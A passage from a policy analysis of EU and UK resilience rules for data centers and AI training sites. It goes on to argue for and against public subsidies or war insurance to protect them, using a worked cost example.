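The EU has the most demanding rules of the three. Its NIS2 directive requires cloud and data center providers to manage all kinds of hazards and to have backups and disaster recovery. A 2024 regulation requires those backups to be far enough from the main site to escape a disaster there. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the directive's definition of a data center service excludes facilities that a company runs only for its own use, so a laboratory's private training site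 may not be covered. The EU's separate law on the physical resilience of critical services exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties, and none of these rules requires a roof that stops drones.

The UK made data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gives operators more government support in an emergency but creates no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require larger data centers to manage risks and report serious incidents. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government described the UK as still weighing new rules.

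### The case for public money

An operator counts only its own losses. Suppose a $1.5 billion measure cuts the chance of total loss by four percentage points, and the loss would cost the operator $30 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The measure would save the operator $1.2 billion on average, so the operator won't buy it, even though the average saving to society as a whole is $1.6 billion. A subsidy of just over $300 million would change the operator's decision and save everyone else $400 million on average.

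Governments already share some risks of this kind. The US terrorism insurance program pays most of insurers' losses above a threshold after a certified attack, but excludes acts in a war that Congress has declared. *War insurance in the Middle East* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that the US development finance agency announced $20 billion of war insurance for ships in the Strait of Hormuz during the Gulf war. The agency had no equivalent for data centers. The EU plans a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", but the money is meant to add capacity rather than protect it.

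The main objection to a subsidy is that the operators can afford to pay for protection themselves. Swiss Re cites forecasts that the five largest cloud companies will invest over $600 billion in 2026, so a subsidy might only replace money they would have spent anyway. Cheap public insurance would also encourage companies to build in dangerous places, since taxpayers would bear part of the risk. Requiring essential services to have tested backups elsewhere would avoid both problems, although their users would probably pay for it through higher prices.

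A subsidy makes sense only for the part of the loss that falls on others, and nobody has a good estimate of that part. CISA had planned to examine how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but Bloomberg Government reports that the work stopped during the 2026 government shutdown. Finishing that study would cost far less than subsidizing one campus.
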